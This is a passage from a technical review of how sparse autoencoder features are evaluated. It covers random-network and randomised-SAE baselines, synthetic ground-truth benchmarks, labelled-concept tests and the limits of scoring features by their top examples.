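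The results for the smallest model are less clear. Heap and colleagues say in one passage that its random versions score relatively low, and in another that they perform similarly to the trained version. A real gap in small models would fit Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated scores separate trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

The paper shows the averages as charts, but it also lists the scores of some randomly sampled features from the largest model, two per layer. Over layers 0, 4, 8 and 12, the eight features average 0.92 for the trained model, 0.83 for the random model with trained embeddings, and 0.51 for the noise control. The first two averages are both far above the control, but the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.05, so the sample is too small to show whether the two models differ.

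Longer SAE training and different dictionary sizes did not change the overall pattern. Scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control, so higher feature scores in a larger model are not enough to show that it has learned cleaner concepts.

Making the SAE worse in some ways also had little effect on the score. For the model with 1 billion parameters, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with 1/32 of the usual number of features and only four active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their interpretability scores were similar. Scores did fall sharply in the later layers when SAEs were trained on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion.

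### What features of a random network respond to

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks had simpler features, and tested this by measuring how each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If $q_t$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy of the distribution is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log q_t$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is zero if the feature fires on only one token, and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, average entropy increased from layer to layer. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not show the same increase, which suggests that their features remained tied to one or a few tokens.

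One feature in layer 16 of the random model with trained embeddings fires almost exclusively on the token "record". It has an entropy of 0.001 and a fuzzing score of 0.969. A feature in layer 20 of the trained model fires on parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. It has an entropy of 0.639 and a fuzzing score of 0.900. The surname feature scores lower even though it must draw on more than the identity of a token.

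Random networks can have such token features because random processing preserves much of the structure of text. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, so that $x = Dz + \epsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ is mostly zeros, and $\epsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon$$

A random matrix changes the directions but leaves $z$ the same, so the output is still a sum of just as few directions. At the input of a language model, each token has its own vector. A random matrix maps every occurrence of "record" to the same new vector, and an SAE can learn a feature for that vector.

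Real transformers also apply nonlinear functions and mix information between tokens. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear networks can increase sparsity, even when their inputs are Gaussian noise. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve the structure of the text or add structure of their own. In the noise control, the network had all its trained weights and the features still scored at chance, which suggests that the text matters more for the scores.

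Heap and colleagues cite contrasting work on chess, in which SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that sparse patterns in language tend to match meanings because a particular word is rare and has its own meaning, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the same way.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clearer gap between random and trained language models, but its features were built from the models' raw dimensions instead of an SAE. Average scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for three random models and 0.76 to 0.84 for their trained counterparts. Of 175 candidate features, none reached the threshold of 0.75 in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that random projections preserve.

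*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained GPT-2 with a random one and found high detection scores in both. As the paper describes the test, 12 of the 14 texts activate the feature, so a scorer that always answers "active" would be right 86% of the time. If that description is accurate, a high score on a random network would mean very little. But it may contain an error, because the standard version of the test in *SAEBench* has ten random texts.

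### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE instead. They used two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with several sparsity methods, and compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions are random and never change, while the encoder trains normally.
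- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point. The encoder trains normally.
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine what activates each feature are random and never change. Only the activation threshold and the decoder train.

GPT-4o-mini produced the automated interpretability score by describing 200 features per SAE and judging 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts for each, so chance is 0.50. With BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, the ordinary SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen decoder 0.88. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. These figures come from a single run.

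Korznikov and colleagues also tested probing and causal editing. In probing, they train a classifier on the one or five features that best separate texts with a concept, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it. Chance accuracy is 50%. In causal editing, they transfer feature activations from one entity to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same.

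The table shows averages over three training runs for BatchTopK on the same layer. Reconstruction is the share of variance in the activations that the SAE explains.

| SAE | Reconstruction | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
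| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues state in their abstract that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen decoder, and no single baseline in the table does as well as the trained SAE on every measure. Over all layers, models and baselines, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. That leaves 19 of 60 gaps non-significant, which is nearly a third, not the rough quarter they report. With three runs each, a non-significant gap is also weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

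The editing results from the other two layers add little. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would fail at every intended change and leave every other fact unchanged. On layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAE scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51, so the trained SAE had hardly any editing success for a baseline to match.

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in probing. The probe uses whichever of a Gemma SAE's 73,728 features fits the concept best, and among so many features, some will correlate with the concept by chance. Even the frozen encoder scored 0.64, and its lead over guessing was about 60% as large as the trained SAE's.

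### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A direction $d$ of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point $r$ can take the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,t$$

where $t$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$. Its cosine similarity with $t$ is then 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in size, so training can take a feature a long way towards a meaningful direction without breaking the constraint.

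Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given true feature lying within the permitted range of any starting direction is practically zero. The calculation rules out exact alignment, but not a similarity of 0.6. When they tightened the required similarity to the starting direction to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with a target perpendicular to that direction, the score for one-feature probing fell to 0.64 and the score for editing to 0.68. They did not report automated interpretability scores for the stricter limits they tried.

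More basically, neither decoder baseline tests the automated score on features with random activations. Explainers and scorers use texts and activations, and the encoder alone determines the activations. The encoder trains normally in both baselines, although constraining the decoder affects it indirectly because the two train together. A high interpretability score for the soft-frozen decoder therefore doesn't show that the score rewards random features.

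The frozen encoder is a much better test, and its features did score lower. Some still scored above chance, but those scores aren't necessarily wrong. The encoder's input is still the activations of a trained language model, which may be similar for texts with related meanings, so a random direction with a high threshold could pick out some groups of related texts. Korznikov and colleagues found features with coherent descriptions among the best-scoring ones from the frozen baselines, including one for words about kindness and positive traits. These examples were chosen from the top of the sample, so they show that coherent features can occur but not how often.

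### Shuffling the decoder and randomising the encoder

Chanin separated the roles of the encoder and decoder more directly, starting with a trained JumpReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B that had about 16,000 features and an L0 of 124.7. In one control, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the features. Each feature still fired on the same texts but added another feature's direction to the reconstruction, so the feature for Socrates might add the direction for base64.

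The average automated interpretability score was 0.790 for both the intact and the shuffled SAE, with standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.005 over three runs. This is expected, because the score doesn't depend on the decoder. Probing doesn't use the decoder either, and its accuracy hardly changed, from 0.858 to 0.857. Causal editing does use the decoder, and its score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

In the other control, Chanin gave the SAE random weights and set a single threshold for all features so that its L0 was 124.5, almost the same as the original's. Matching L0 matters because features that fire more or less often would change the difficulty of the test. The automated score fell by 0.096, to 0.694. This drop is about ten times its standard error, so it can't plausibly be noise.

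The random features' score of 0.694 is below the 0.71 that a constant answer can get in this test. The intact SAE's 0.790 is only about a quarter of the way from 0.71 to a perfect score. Chanin used 200 features per run here to save computation. The intact SAE averaged 0.820 in the runs with 1,000 features, a difference that noise doesn't easily explain, so the comparisons between versions are more trustworthy than the absolute values.

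Shuffling the decoder can ruin every feature's direction without lowering the automated score, which is strong evidence against using the score to measure an SAE's overall quality. But shuffling does not change what each feature responds to, so a valid measure of monosemanticity should stay the same. The result is therefore no evidence against using the score to measure monosemanticity.

### Learned computation or single meanings

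The random transformers have learned nothing about language, apart from the trained embeddings in one version, yet their features can score about as well as those of trained models. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned to compute, because single-token features could produce that score in a network that computes nothing useful.

The scores may still be right about those features. If a feature fires only on "record", a description that names the word should predict its activations well. If each token counts as a concept, the feature is monosemantic and its high score is correct.

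The same feature looks less monosemantic when judged by meaning. Its printed examples include a researcher's record of publications and a refinery running at a record 1.2 million barrels a day, which use "record" in two different senses. Another feature of the same random model fires on the token "lat" in the web address of the *Los Angeles Times*, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov, which share those letters but no meaning. How much the random-network results count against monosemanticity therefore depends on whether a token qualifies as a concept.

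Some examples on either list are troubling. The explainer described one feature of the random model as responding to imported goods or to the informal word "u", and the description's fuzzing score was 0.948. Either the feature has two unrelated triggers or part of the description is wrong, and either way the score is not good evidence of a single meaning. For another feature, all five printed examples contain the letters "unted", as in "haunted" and "undaunted", but the description is about the token "ol". That description still scored 0.926, perhaps because it adds that the token often occurs at the end of words. Trained models have similar cases. A feature in the trained model's first layer scored 0.970 with a description that covers fragments of both "install" and "intimidate".

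Average scores may even favour simple features. The sampled features from layers 0 to 12 of the trained model have an average entropy of 0.14 and an average score of 0.92, while those from layers 16 to 28 have an entropy of 0.52 and a score of 0.79. Eight features per group are too few for a firm conclusion, but Heap and colleagues also found in their larger comparison that scores tend to fall as entropy rises. They found exceptions only in the trained model, where some features fired on many different tokens and still scored highly, and an average can hide these features.

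Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, one kind of training text and one language model as explainer and scorer. They claim that average scores can fail to distinguish trained transformers from random ones, but explicitly don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in the trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs.

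Both groups recommend routinely including random baselines in evaluations, and Korznikov and colleagues add that researchers should interpret the gap between trained and random scores separately for each metric. For the automated score, the useful SAE baseline is a random encoder with matched L0, because the decoder baselines still let the encoder learn. A gap over that baseline indicates that training the SAE made its features easier to describe. A claim about what the language model has learned also needs a comparison with a random transformer, preferably one that keeps the trained embeddings, so that researchers don't credit later layers with similarities between words that the embeddings already contain.

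## Tests where the right answer is known

Random baselines can show that a score stays high when nothing has been learned, but not whether better SAEs score higher than worse ones when both are properly trained. To test that, researchers need concepts they know in advance. Some build artificial activations from true features they chose, and others use words, texts and images that people have already labelled.

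### A synthetic model with 16,384 true features

To make a synthetic model, researchers write a dictionary of concepts and generate activations from it. They then train an SAE on the activations alone and compare what it learned with the dictionary. The list of concepts is fixed, so nobody has to decide how finely to divide them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, objected that earlier synthetic models were too small and unrealistic to compare SAE designs, since some had fewer than ten independent features. Their standard model, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. Each true feature has a random direction $d_i$ of length 1 and a probability $p_i$ of being present, which ranges from 40% for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest. To make an activation vector $a$, the program draws a normally distributed random number $g_i$ for every feature, with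 weak correlations between features, and computes

$$z_i = \mathbf{1}\big[g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)\big], \qquad c_i = z_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i\varepsilon_i), \qquad a = b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

The first formula determines which features are present. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns each probability into a threshold, so a feature with $p_i$ = 0.4 is present when $g_i$ is above 0.25, and one with $p_i$ = 0.0005 is present when $g_i$ is above 3.29. The second formula gives each present feature a strength, typically between 4 and 5, with random variation $\varepsilon_i$. The third adds up the directions and a fixed offset $b$.

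The program also arranges 10,880 of the features into 128 trees. A feature can be present only if its parent is, and features with the same parent cannot be present together. For example, a golden retriever is always a dog and never a poodle. On average, 34 features are present at once. A typical direction has a similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, so a feature present at strength 5 also registers at about 0.75 on that neighbour.

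The benchmark's SAEs have 4,096 features, a quarter of the true number, because SAEs for real language models are probably too small as well.

### Matching directions and matching firings

Two yardsticks compare the SAE with the truth. GT-MCC, the ground-truth mean correlation coefficient, compares directions. A matching algorithm pairs each SAE direction $w_j$ with a different true direction $d_i$ so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and the score is the average over the $m$ pairs:

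$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

A perfect dictionary scores 1, and a random one would score roughly 0.15, because that is about how similar a random direction is to the closest of the 16,384 true directions.

GT-F1 compares firings. For each SAE feature and its best-matching true feature, precision $P$ is the share of the SAE feature's firings on which the true feature is present, and recall $R$ is the share of the true feature's occurrences on which the SAE feature fires. The score is the average over SAE features of

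$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose an SAE feature fires on two equally common true features that never occur together, and its direction lies halfway between their perpendicular directions. For either true feature, its similarity is 0.71, its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.67. Suppose another SAE feature has exactly the direction of one true feature and fires only on that feature, but misses half of its occurrences. Its similarity and precision are both 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F1 is also 0.67. GT-F1 therefore gives a mixed feature and an incomplete one the same score. Both metrics measure how well an SAE recovers the true features, which is broader than monosemanticity. Precision alone would be closer to a measure of monosemanticity.

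No SAE came close to perfect recovery. The best design, Matryoshka, reached a GT-F1 of about 0.88, while supervised classifiers trained directly on the activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common true features. Good reconstruction did not imply good recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose active features one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but did poorly on both measures.

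Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test. Its data suits SAEs because each activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions, so an SAE that fails here is unlikely to work on a real language model. An SAE that succeeds could still fail on real activations, which may contain concepts that no single direction represents. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate, so the benchmark can't be set to match those values. The synthetic results do reproduce several patterns from real models, such as Matryoshka SAEs probing well but reconstructing poorly. This is some evidence that the benchmark is realistic, but researchers already knew those patterns, and correctly predicting a new one would be stronger evidence.

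### Which benchmarks track the truth

Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k to test the benchmarks themselves. The test covered 35 SAEs, five designs at seven sparsity levels each, and asked whether SAEs with higher benchmark scores also recovered more of the truth. Three benchmarks could be adapted to synthetic data:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few SAE features to predict whether a true feature, or a logical combination of two or three, is present.
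- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of four related concepts, removes the SAE features that matter most to one of them, and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the other three.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. It then removes the SAE features most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears.

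The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, for true features that the SAEs had room to learn. If a benchmark were unrelated to the truth, its correlation across 35 independent SAEs would typically be within about 0.17 of zero.

| Benchmark | SAE features used or removed | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single true features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
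| Probing, single true features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing, combinations | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best. Adding the combinations is useful because a human concept may not correspond to a single feature of the model. Chanin gives the example of the letter L, which a model might represent as a capital or lowercase L.

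SCR did reasonably well with 10 features removed, the usual setting, but with 500 removed, better SAEs tended to score lower. Even at the usual setting, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true directions and true activations, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At its usual setting, TPP had no detectable relationship with GT-MCC and a clearly negative one with GT-F1.

Chanin counts a benchmark as successful if it tracks either GT-MCC or GT-F1. This is too lenient, because a benchmark could pass merely by giving higher scores to SAEs with more active features. As L0 rises, GT-MCC stays level or rises gently, while GT-F1 falls for four of the five designs. Such a benchmark could therefore correlate positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1, as TPP does with 500 features removed. Comparing SAEs with the same L0 would rule this out.

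Sparse probing also has a ceiling effect. When probes used 16 SAE features to predict a single true feature, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The accuracy ranking is still somewhat informative, but the differences are smaller than one percentage point. On real data, a designer who saw two SAEs score 0.99 might conclude that they were equally good even if one had recovered the true directions much better.

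Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the synthetic model, with rarer features, more common features, or features whose strengths varied more. Among trained SAEs, the correlation between SCR and GT-MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across the variants. Chanin takes this as evidence that SCR is fragile, but each variant had only five trained SAEs. Correlations between unrelated rankings of five items have a standard deviation of 0.5. SCR's failure with the perfect SAE is better evidence against it.

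None of these correlations covers automated interpretability, the score most often used as evidence of monosemanticity, because synthetic features have no text to describe. Chanin also had to leave out causal editing, which needs a real language model. The good results for sparse probing can't replace a test of automated interpretability, because probing tests whether SAE features carry information about a chosen concept, not whether a description fits a feature.

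### Correct and reversed descriptions

Zhang and Wang tested description-based scores on synthetic features, but on a narrower question. They gave each of 80 features a correct description and a reversed one, which swapped the inputs that activate the feature strongly with those that activate it moderately but left the set of activating inputs unchanged. A score passed on a feature if it was higher for the correct description.

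DAME, which has a scorer rank texts by activation strength, passed the test on all 80 features. A score based on binned magnitudes, like those used in simulation, passed on 67. Scores based on yes-or-no answers, such as detection and fuzzing, passed on at most 22.

The test shows that DAME is more sensitive to activation strength than binned magnitudes are. The low figure for yes-or-no scoring follows from the test's design, because both descriptions predict activity on the same inputs and a perfect yes-or-no scorer would score them equally. Frequent ties would also explain why yes-or-no scoring passed on fewer than 40 features, the number expected from guessing.

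The result doesn't show whether a second meaning lowers a feature's score, because the correct and reversed descriptions cover the same inputs. Researchers could test this by merging two features with known descriptions into one artificial feature and checking whether its score falls. Based on the argument about Socrates and Los Angeles, DAME might fail that test if the description named both meanings.

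Zhang and Wang also used known concepts to check their finding that high-dominance features in real SAEs tend to get lower DAME scores. Across 210 synthetic SAEs with 128 to 1,024 features, they measured how concentrated each feature's firings were in a single concept, corrected for how common the concept was. The quarter of features with the highest dominance scored lower on this measure overall than the rest (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²). In a separate correlation-based analysis, the gap was significant in 71 of 105 SAEs.

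This measure ignores missed occurrences, so it comes closer to measuring monosemanticity than GT-F1 does. It also doesn't use a language model, so the scorer's weaknesses alone can't explain the finding. It supports the finding but doesn't validate DAME itself. That would require showing that individual features with higher DAME scores are also the ones whose firings stay within one concept.

### Two meanings of one word

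Words with several meanings offer a simple test on a real language model. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, took 1,112 sentence pairs from an existing dataset. Both sentences in a pair contain the same word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, "space" has the same meaning in sentences about the space in a jungle and the space between someone's teeth, but a different meaning in a sentence about outer space.

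The researchers fed each sentence to GPT-2 small and recorded which SAE feature was most active on the word. Two sentences should share that feature only if the word has the same meaning in both. The researchers counted a shared feature as a positive answer and computed accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and specificity, which is the share of different-meaning pairs that got different features.

These measures are easy to misread. Minegishi and colleagues calculated that an SAE whose features activate at random would get an accuracy of 0.5 and an F1 near zero, but an almost perfect specificity, because two random choices from 24,576 features hardly ever coincide. If the strongest feature always identified the word and ignored its meaning, recall would be 1, precision 0.5 and F1 0.67, so an SAE can get a respectable F1 without separating any meanings.

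In their main result, Minegishi and colleagues found the highest F1 for ordinary ReLU SAEs, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although a caption in their appendix puts JumpReLU first. They conclude that newer activation functions, which improve the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, do not necessarily give more monosemantic features. That general point is reasonable, but F1 alone can't support the ranking, since an SAE can gain F1 by giving the same answer more often. The TopK SAEs also kept 96 to 384 features active on each token, so the result may not hold for sparser SAEs.

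Specificity rose from about the sixth layer onwards, and it was higher for the output of the attention mechanism than for other parts of the layer. The paper takes both results as signs that the model separates meanings there. But F1 was lower for attention, and features that agreed less often on every pair, whatever the meaning, would also produce higher specificity and lower F1.

The test also uses only the most active feature, which Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge may reflect something other than the word's meaning. It can't establish that any feature is monosemantic, because two different features for the two meanings of "space" could each also respond to Korean text. A shared feature isn't necessarily polysemantic either, because it might represent the word itself, with other features representing its meaning in context.

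### Separating labelled topics

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, used texts and words with category labels, such as news topics and parts of speech. They argue that a unit can respond to several concepts and still count as monosemantic if its activation strength shows which concept is present. Their separability score measures how distinct the strengths are. If $f_i$ is the distribution of the unit's activations on concept $i$, $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ is entropy, then

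$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if none of them overlap. A unit that is active for only one concept automatically gets a score of 1.

On all five datasets, SAE features were more separable than the neurons of the underlying model, Gemma 2 2B. On DBpedia, a set of texts in 14 categories, the average score was 0.405 for neurons, 0.621 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. The gain was smallest on a dataset of emotions, where the scores were 0.322, 0.431 and 0.446. SAE features also did better on a simpler measure, the overlap between lists of the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the neurons appeared on all four lists, compared with about 18% of the features in the smaller SAE.

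But separability differs from monosemanticity in the usual sense. With four news topics, for example, a feature that responds to all four, each at a different strength, scores 1. A feature that responds strongly to sport, and weakly and equally to the other three, is far more specific but scores only 0.64.

Rare features can also score highly by luck. If a feature unrelated to the topics fires on only one text in the sample, it is active for only one topic and scores 1. If it fires on two texts and the four topics are equally common, it has a one in four chance of scoring 1. Neurons are active on most inputs and can't benefit this way, so rarity could account for part of the gap between neurons and SAE features. Scoring a random encoder with the same L0 would show how large that part is.

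### Birds that differ in one attribute

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), by contrast, reduce every activation to on or off, because they consider a feature that encodes several concepts at different strengths insufficiently disentangled. Their SAEs decompose the output of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. The labels come from photographs of birds annotated for 312 attributes and of everyday scenes annotated for 80 kinds of object.

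For each attribute, an algorithm looks for up to three features that together fire on the right images. It picks the feature that fits the labels best, sets aside the labelled images that this feature covers, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. It stops early if the fit no longer improves. If $y_a$ marks the images with attribute $a$, $S_a$ is the set of chosen features and $z_l$ marks the images on which feature $l$ fires, the matching score is

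$$\text{MATCHScore} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A} F_1\Big(y_a,\ \bigvee_{l \in S_a} z_l\Big)$$

The symbol ∨ means that at least one of the features fires. The printed formula requires all of them to fire, but the algorithm does not. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain an accidental match, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE when they compare dictionaries of different sizes.

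A match may still be a coincidence. If nearly all birds with spotted breasts in the photographs belong to one species, a feature for the species will fit the attribute well. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs that differ in a single respect. They kept 2,933 pairs of birds in which one attribute changes, such as a breast pattern from solid to spotted, and 2,534 pairs of scenes in which one kind of object disappears. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in firing for the features matched to the added attribute, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed one, then

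$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Perfect features would score 2 on the birds and 1 on the scenes, where nothing is added.

The researchers then compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. TAPAScore dropped to nearly zero in both controls, and the matching score fell clearly. The MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's images are, hardly changed. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses its average to rank SAEs, but Klotz and colleagues concede that its designers meant it for individual features. Some features of an untrained SAE may group similar inputs, as with the random encoders for language models, which could explain the untrained SAE's result but not the result for random activations.

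SAEs that scored well on matching did not always score well on responding to changes. For TopK SAEs on the birds, matching improved until the dictionary had 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Across all SAEs, the two scores correlated positively on the birds, but on the scenes the correlation was close to zero for sets of features and negative for single features. A feature can evidently match a label in ordinary photographs but not respond when only the labelled attribute changes.

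When an edit left an attribute unchanged, the matched features still switched on or off in 12% of cases on the scenes and 21% on the birds. The paper calls this drift low, but 21% is a lot for attributes that should have stayed the same. The drift may not inflate TAPAScore, because changes in both directions largely cancel out. Some of the switching may come from the images, since reviewers rejected about 10% of a sample of bird pairs that the automatic check had passed.

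### Labels and the model's own concepts

All the tests on real data assume that the labels match the network's concepts. Klotz and colleagues give an example where this assumption seems wrong. The features matched to "orange upperparts" fired most strongly on orange birds, but three of the top four birds had orange underparts, so the test counted them as errors. If the network's concept is "orange bird", the features may be perfectly monosemantic and the label too specific. In another case, the birds did have striped breasts and the annotation was wrong.

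Labels can also make a feature look more monosemantic than it is. A feature that fires on both striped bird breasts and zebra crossings would score well on a dataset that contains only birds. Likewise, testing a sport feature against news topics can't show that it also responds to base64.

Zhang and Wang argue that researchers could in principle infer a real language model's true concepts, but only if the dictionary has about as many features as the model has concepts and people can verify concepts at that level of detail. They have not confirmed either condition for any SAE.

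Tests of this kind also leave out most features. The bird test has 312 attributes and matches at most three features to each, so it can match no more than 936 features. In a dictionary of 4,096, that leaves over three quarters untested. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched features represent backgrounds or low-level visual patterns. These features could also be monosemantic, but there are no labels to test them against.

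## Weak activations, missed cases and heavily used features

Labelled tests leave most features out. Scores that need no labels cover more features, but they test each one on only a few dozen texts, often including the ones that activate it most strongly. A feature that looks clear in those texts may respond to something else when it activates weakly, or may stay inactive on texts where people would expect it to activate. Most reported averages also weight every feature equally, no matter how much the SAE uses it.

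### One neuron, three apparent meanings

The best-known warning about top examples predates SAEs for language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed BERT, an early language model, 624,712 sentences from four collections, which were Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. BERT's final layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, one per neuron. The researchers read the ten sentences from each collection that most activated a given neuron.

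Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three datasets. Its top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one of the Wikipedia sets described historical events and began with a date, and those from the novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

Other neurons behaved similarly. Two annotators examined each set of ten sentences, and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of sets drawn at random. But the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the pattern looks like a property of the neuron but depends on the dataset. Random directions in the activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

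They attribute it mainly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close neighbours and share a topic. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, so the top sentences in each form a different group of neighbours. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one found 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

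The top sentences from different collections also often activated a neuron at different strengths. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten sentences from two collections, the ranges of activation overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron less than any of the ten from the other.

Some patterns held in all four collections. The researchers checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30% of neuron–token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs.

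These results don't carry over directly to SAEs, because a BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, while an SAE feature is zero on most inputs. The feature's top examples are therefore less likely to be an arbitrary group of neighbours. But the problem hasn't disappeared. In experiments by van der Ben and colleagues, the Apertus feature that received a different description on each of four corpora may be a recent example.

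### Sampling by activation decile

EleutherAI's scoring pipeline is designed to avoid relying on top examples. According to Zhang and Wang, it sorts a feature's activating examples by strength, divides them into ten equal groups (deciles), and draws the same number from each.

Suppose a feature activates strongly on 800 texts about Socrates and weakly on 200 about Los Angeles. Its 20 strongest texts are all about Socrates. A sample of 50 with five texts from each activation decile includes ten about Los Angeles. A scorer with the description "Socrates" identifies only 40 of the 50 activating texts, and balanced accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Decile sampling can therefore expose a second meaning, but only if the description leaves it out.

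Each decile contains the same number of examples, but deciles can cover very different ranges of activation strength. If a feature's activations go up to 10 but nine in ten are below 2, nine of the ten deciles come from the bottom fifth of the range. That is appropriate if every activation matters equally, but it gives little weight to the strong activations that contribute most to the reconstruction. *SAEBench* gives them more weight by drawing some examples with probability proportional to activation.

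Decile sampling doesn't remove the illusion found in BERT, because the deciles still come from one corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several corpora. Decile sampling also doesn't reveal missed cases, because all the sampled texts activate the feature.

### Measuring what a feature misses

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to its known activating examples. It gives the example of a feature that may activate only on harmful requests yet fail to activate on many of them, so anyone who used it to detect harmful requests would miss those.

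Earlier studies usually looked for similar texts with the help of a description. If the feature then failed to activate, either the feature or the description could be at fault. Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the description:

1. They run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 short snippets that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest, and five are drawn with a preference for stronger activations.
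2. GPT-4.1-mini reads the snippets, with the activating tokens marked, and writes ten new ones that share their common traits and vary in the same ways.
3. They run the new snippets through the model and the SAE. The feature's sensitivity is the share of snippets that activate it.

In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new snippets less likely to activate the feature. The researchers think this was because some descriptions were too general.

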